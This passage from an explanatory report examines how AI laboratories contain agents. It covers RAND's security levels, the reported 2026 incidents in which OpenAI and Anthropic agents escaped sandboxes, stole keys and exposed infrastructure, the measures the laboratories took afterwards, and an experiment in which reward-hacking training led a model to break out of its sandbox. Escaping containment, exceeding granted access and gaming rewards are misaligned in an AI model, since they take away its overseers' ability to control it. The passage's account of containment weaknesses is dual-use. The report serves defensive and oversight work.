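A fall in the number of published flaws would be weak evidence that fewer remain. FIRST says that such dips often happen only because the people who process reports were ill or on holiday. The cost of finding flaws is also a misleading measure. OpenAI's cost per Linux exploit more than halved between July and October, although flaws should become more expensive to find as they run out. The newer model was probably so much better that its improvement masked any decline in the number left.

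To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run the same model, with the same budget, on successive versions of a sandbox component such as QEMU or gVisor. If it finds fewer exploitable flaws each time, and mostly in new code, then maintainers are depleting the old ones. Running successive models on one fixed version would show how many more flaws each new model finds. For containment purposes, the supply of flaws is shrinking only if the newest model finds fewer in the current version than its predecessor found in the previous one.

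The overlap between separate searches also gives an estimate of what is left. If one search finds a flaws, another finds b, and c of them are the same, the total number is roughly

N ≈ ab / c.

If two models find 60 and 50 flaws in a proxy, with ten in common, the estimated total is 300, and about 200 remain unfound. If they have 40 in common, the estimated total is 75, and only about five remain. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Models with similar training tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low, so a laboratory should treat it as a minimum. It also covers only the kinds of flaws these models can find.

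To turn Torvalds's remark into evidence about sandboxes, maintainers of kernels, hypervisors and proxies would have to publish how many confirmed flaws they receive and fix each month, and when each flaw entered the code. Laboratories would also have to publish how long a fix takes to reach their running sandboxes. OpenAI's two Linux searches are a start, but the model, the budget and the kernel version all differed between them.

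## Assessments of laboratory security

An agent that breaks out of its sandbox usually ends up in another part of the laboratory's own network, where staff can stop it by shutting down the machines it uses or cutting its connection to its model. A serious loss of control would begin when they could no longer stop it, for example because the agent had copied its weights to a computer outside the laboratory. To do that, it would have to cross the internal network, obtain credentials, reach the weights and avoid detection until the copying was finished.

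### From a broken sandbox to stolen weights

Stolen credentials are often the quickest way for an agent to move through an internal network, because a valid key saves it from having to find another flaw. A firewall offers little protection if those credentials also allow the agent to reconfigure the network. In July 2026, agents that had taken over part of OpenAI's research cluster used stolen keys to set up load balancers, services that accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. OpenAI says this may have exposed a small part of its research infrastructure to the internet.

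Weights are hard to steal partly because they are so large. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimates that a leading model takes up terabytes. Copying two terabytes over an outgoing connection takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but 185 days at one megabit per second. A limit on the connection's speed still works when an agent controls all the software on the server, provided the hardware enforces it.

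Staff have to know everywhere a model is running to shut it down. By 23 July, teams at OpenAI had reported stopping all work with the family of models behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and the company had locked down the weights. On 29 July it shut down another saved version from the same family, which it had found still in use with little traffic.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report has become a common standard for judging how well a laboratory protects its weights. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and AI company employees, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They estimated which attackers could use each one, then defined five security levels (SLs) by which attackers a system at each level should be able to stop.

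| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Accounts with only the rights they need, limits on shared accounts |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Frequent updates, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
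| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output speed, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers its lists of measures as rough benchmarks, so a laboratory might reach the same level of protection with slightly different ones. In 2024, RAND thought that no one could yet reach SL5.

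### Where the leading laboratories stand

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) noted that nobody publicly states the laboratories' security levels (SLs). She estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading companies at roughly SL3, which would stop criminals and insiders but not states.

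Thiergart also helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from several laboratories. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so the group evidently doesn't think laboratories can reach it now.

Broader scorecards are less useful for judging laboratory security. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports low marks for every large laboratory, but the index grades safety in general. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, though those commitments don't show what the audits would find.

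The July incident is better evidence, at least about OpenAI's research environment. Limits on shared accounts and unnecessary rights are SL1 measures, yet many of OpenAI's containers shared one proxy credential by design, and some service accounts had far too many rights. RAND probably had human users in mind when it wrote about shared accounts, and OpenAI may have protected its weights much better than its test containers. Even so, rating a whole company at a single level can hide large differences in security between parts of its network, and agents start in a part built for researchers' convenience.

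Anthropic has admitted to a similar weakness. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in another organisation's environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the incidents showed it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3, but its benchmark is for protecting model weights, and Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents.

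OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings about the July attack, and Anthropic said in August that it was planning an independent review with METR. Reviews of particular incidents can't establish a laboratory's security level. For SL3 and above, RAND recommends giving an elite outside team access to the design and code of the defences and having it attack them. Published results from such an exercise would be much stronger evidence than the informal estimates.

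### A model as an insider

RAND's security levels concern people who want to steal model weights. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter article, lists a model that copies itself out as a separate threat. Because an agent already has access to a computer inside the laboratory, the closest human comparison is an employee. SL1 and SL2 don't cover insiders, so SL3 is the lowest level that applies.

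SL3 may still be too low. RAND calls for four independent layers at SL4 partly because leading states have large numbers of zero-days. A model that can find many unknown flaws has an insider's position and some of a state's technical resources, so a laboratory that could stop a disgruntled employee might not be able to stop its own agents.

RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed, but AI agents may make many more attempts than a human spy. A spy can usually make only a few before someone notices, whereas a laboratory may run tens of thousands of agents in one set of tests.

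Unlike a state, a model can't break into a building or plant a listening device, although it could try to deceive or bribe an employee who has access. The guards and shielded rooms of the higher security levels therefore matter less for containing models than the limits on software, networks and credentials.

Measures designed for employees don't transfer well to models. A laboratory can check an engineer's background and require a second engineer to approve a sensitive action. If both engineers are copies of the same model, the second approval adds little, because whatever leads one copy to misbehave may affect the other. RAND recommends occasional tests of employees' integrity at SL4. The nearest equivalent for a model is a decoy target, like those OpenAI used with GPT-6 Astra, but the model may recognise the decoy as a test.

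Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect defences against these models to overlap substantially with defences against states. Their first draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned models, which they leave to later versions.

Protecting the weights also wouldn't prevent every serious escape. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without copying their own weights. The laboratory's knowledge of how to build better models is another valuable target. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. An agent that helps with research may have access to such code, and a limit on connection speed that stops terabytes of weights from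 leaving would hardly delay a few lines of text.

### What the laboratories changed in 2026

OpenAI first removed the agents' ways out. From 20 July it required all workloads in its research container service to run in microVM sandboxes and at first blocked all their outbound network access. It blocked the package proxy and later removed it from the service. It also added controls to stop anyone creating internet-facing load balancers.

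OpenAI's longer-term plan puts high-risk agents behind two separate network barriers, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. The plan forbids these agents both direct and "transitive" internet access, which applies Lampson's rule to the cluster. They may use a service that supplies stored web content when their work requires it. OpenAI will have to restrict that service carefully, because in May the company's agents used an earlier web relay to create a repository on Hugging Face.

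OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly for software flaws and insecure settings. Regular tests are useful because several small changes can make a secure network vulnerable. In August the company said parts of this programme were still under way.

OpenAI applied stricter rules to GPT-6 Astra once it could no longer rule out that the model had Critical hacking skill. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) lists requirements for isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and stronger protection and encryption for the model's weights. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them.

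Eleven days later, many of Astra's workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then the strictest rules also covered all other cyber-related work. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It reported restarting its largest planned run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release, adds that the company encrypts saved versions of the model and requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use such a model internally.

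Anthropic halted outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents, and briefly halted its own. Both had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes, and it now tells unreleased models to try to escape from its virtual machines so that staff can fix the weaknesses the models find. Anthropic also searched the records of recent internal tests and found no model that had broken through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

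Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. The company told Axios that it wanted time to harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

According to the same article, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic had started this effort before the July incidents, in early April, when it judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Product teams stopped work on most new features, and each reassigned team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer.

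By then Anthropic's computing clusters blocked all outbound traffic by default, and fewer accounts had permanent access to systems that hold model weights. Anthropic had also retired some shared internal services, the kind of component through which OpenAI's agents escaped. It concedes that it overlooked tests in this work, especially those run by other organisations, from which its models then escaped.

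Both companies expanded the automatic monitoring of their agents. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

### What stronger isolation costs

Thiergart and colleagues would put a laboratory's whole development network behind an air gap, the strongest form of network isolation, which leaves no connection to outside networks. Inside that network, model weights would stay in even more isolated "enclaves" that run only tested and approved code. Agents constantly write new code, so their experiments would have to run elsewhere on the network.

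Each enclave would be in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Staff would have to carry larger transfers between buildings on encrypted disks. Laboratories that train one model across several sites exchange large amounts of data between those sites, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule might make this impossible. They suggest one speculative alternative, which is to exchange training updates once a day by disk.

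It is even less clear how a laboratory could sell access to a model at SL5. RAND exempts models in commercial use from its isolation rule, and says that protecting them at SL5 would need new technology. Thiergart asked in her talk whether a laboratory at SL5 could keep running its models for users. Limits on output speed could also interfere with use, though less severely. Some of RAND's experts thought these limits would be very effective and hardly affect normal use, while others thought they would do little for security and seriously harm legitimate work.

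An air-gapped network also needs a safe way to bring in data and software. Thiergart and colleagues want staff to quarantine outside data until it passes automatic and human checks, but they admit that nobody can yet reliably detect material designed to manipulate a model. The same checks could delay security patches, which would give agents already inside the network more time to exploit known flaws.

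Removing services from a laboratory's network could give agents more reason to attack the barriers that remain. If an agent's task depends on a removed service, the task becomes impossible, and the agent may start looking for a way out, as OpenAI's agents did in May. Anthropic therefore advises testers to confirm that every task is solvable before they run it.

Better hardware would allow stronger separation, but it takes years to arrive. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to protect the model weights even after an attacker has taken over the host computer. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't fully do this on their own, because their memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host's main processor. Formally verified components such as the seL4 kernel cover only a small part of the software a laboratory runs.

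OpenAI says its new requirements have caused "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. RAND likewise expects SL4 to require significantly more sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a laboratory can't protect the weights without cutting the number drastically, for example to a few dozen, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Thiergart thinks separating staff as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

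Some tests need internet access, such as those that measure how an agent handles live websites. Anthropic and its outside testers decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the permitted scope. OpenAI allows some research to fetch live pages on a case-by-case basis. Each exception restores some of the risk that the new rules were meant to remove, so stored copies of websites are safer where the test can be run with them.

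Outside testing firms use their own sandboxes and agent programs. Anthropic now asks those that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every test. The only permitted connection should be to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. Before the real test, testers should also let the model try to escape under close human supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox.

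Anthropic could avoid relying on these firms' security by having them work inside its own network, but it would then control the equipment and records used to test it, making the results less independent. Verified isolation at the testing firm seems the better compromise, though a small firm may struggle to afford it.

Competition makes all of these burdens harder to accept, as Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the company's pause a positive sign and argued that laboratories should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view, says there is no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic will do so.

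### Can security engineering be enough?

RAND's experts disagreed even about whether security measures could stop human attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The second view implies that containment would be difficult if future models become as capable as those states' hackers.

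The case for security engineering is that defences can improve along with the models. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and thinks this will let its safeguards keep pace. If the layers of defence are independent, no single layer has to be perfect. The July agents relied heavily on a shared service, stolen keys and excessive permissions, and laboratories already know how to remove or restrict all three.

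Thiergart thinks that no system could permanently contain a superintelligence, though strong containment could buy time to find better solutions. She disagrees with the optimists mainly about future models. A laboratory can test its defences against today's models but not against models that don't exist yet.

OpenAI doesn't rely on containment alone and calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour by its models. Anthropic similarly argues that containment and monitoring can catch dangerous actions but don't address why a model takes them.

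An experiment by Anthropic suggests that training strongly affects whether a model tries to escape. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack internal and outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so this experiment, like AISI's supply-chain tests, is better evidence about willingness than about skill.

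Laboratories can make models less inclined to escape by fixing the tasks they train on, but this takes a lot of work. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. It later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings.

It is also hard to confirm that a model has no inclination to escape. In a later assessment of the July incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution, to see whether a model stays within its limits when it can't succeed. Until such tests have a record of predicting what models do in real networks, a laboratory would be unwise to loosen a model's isolation because it has passed them.
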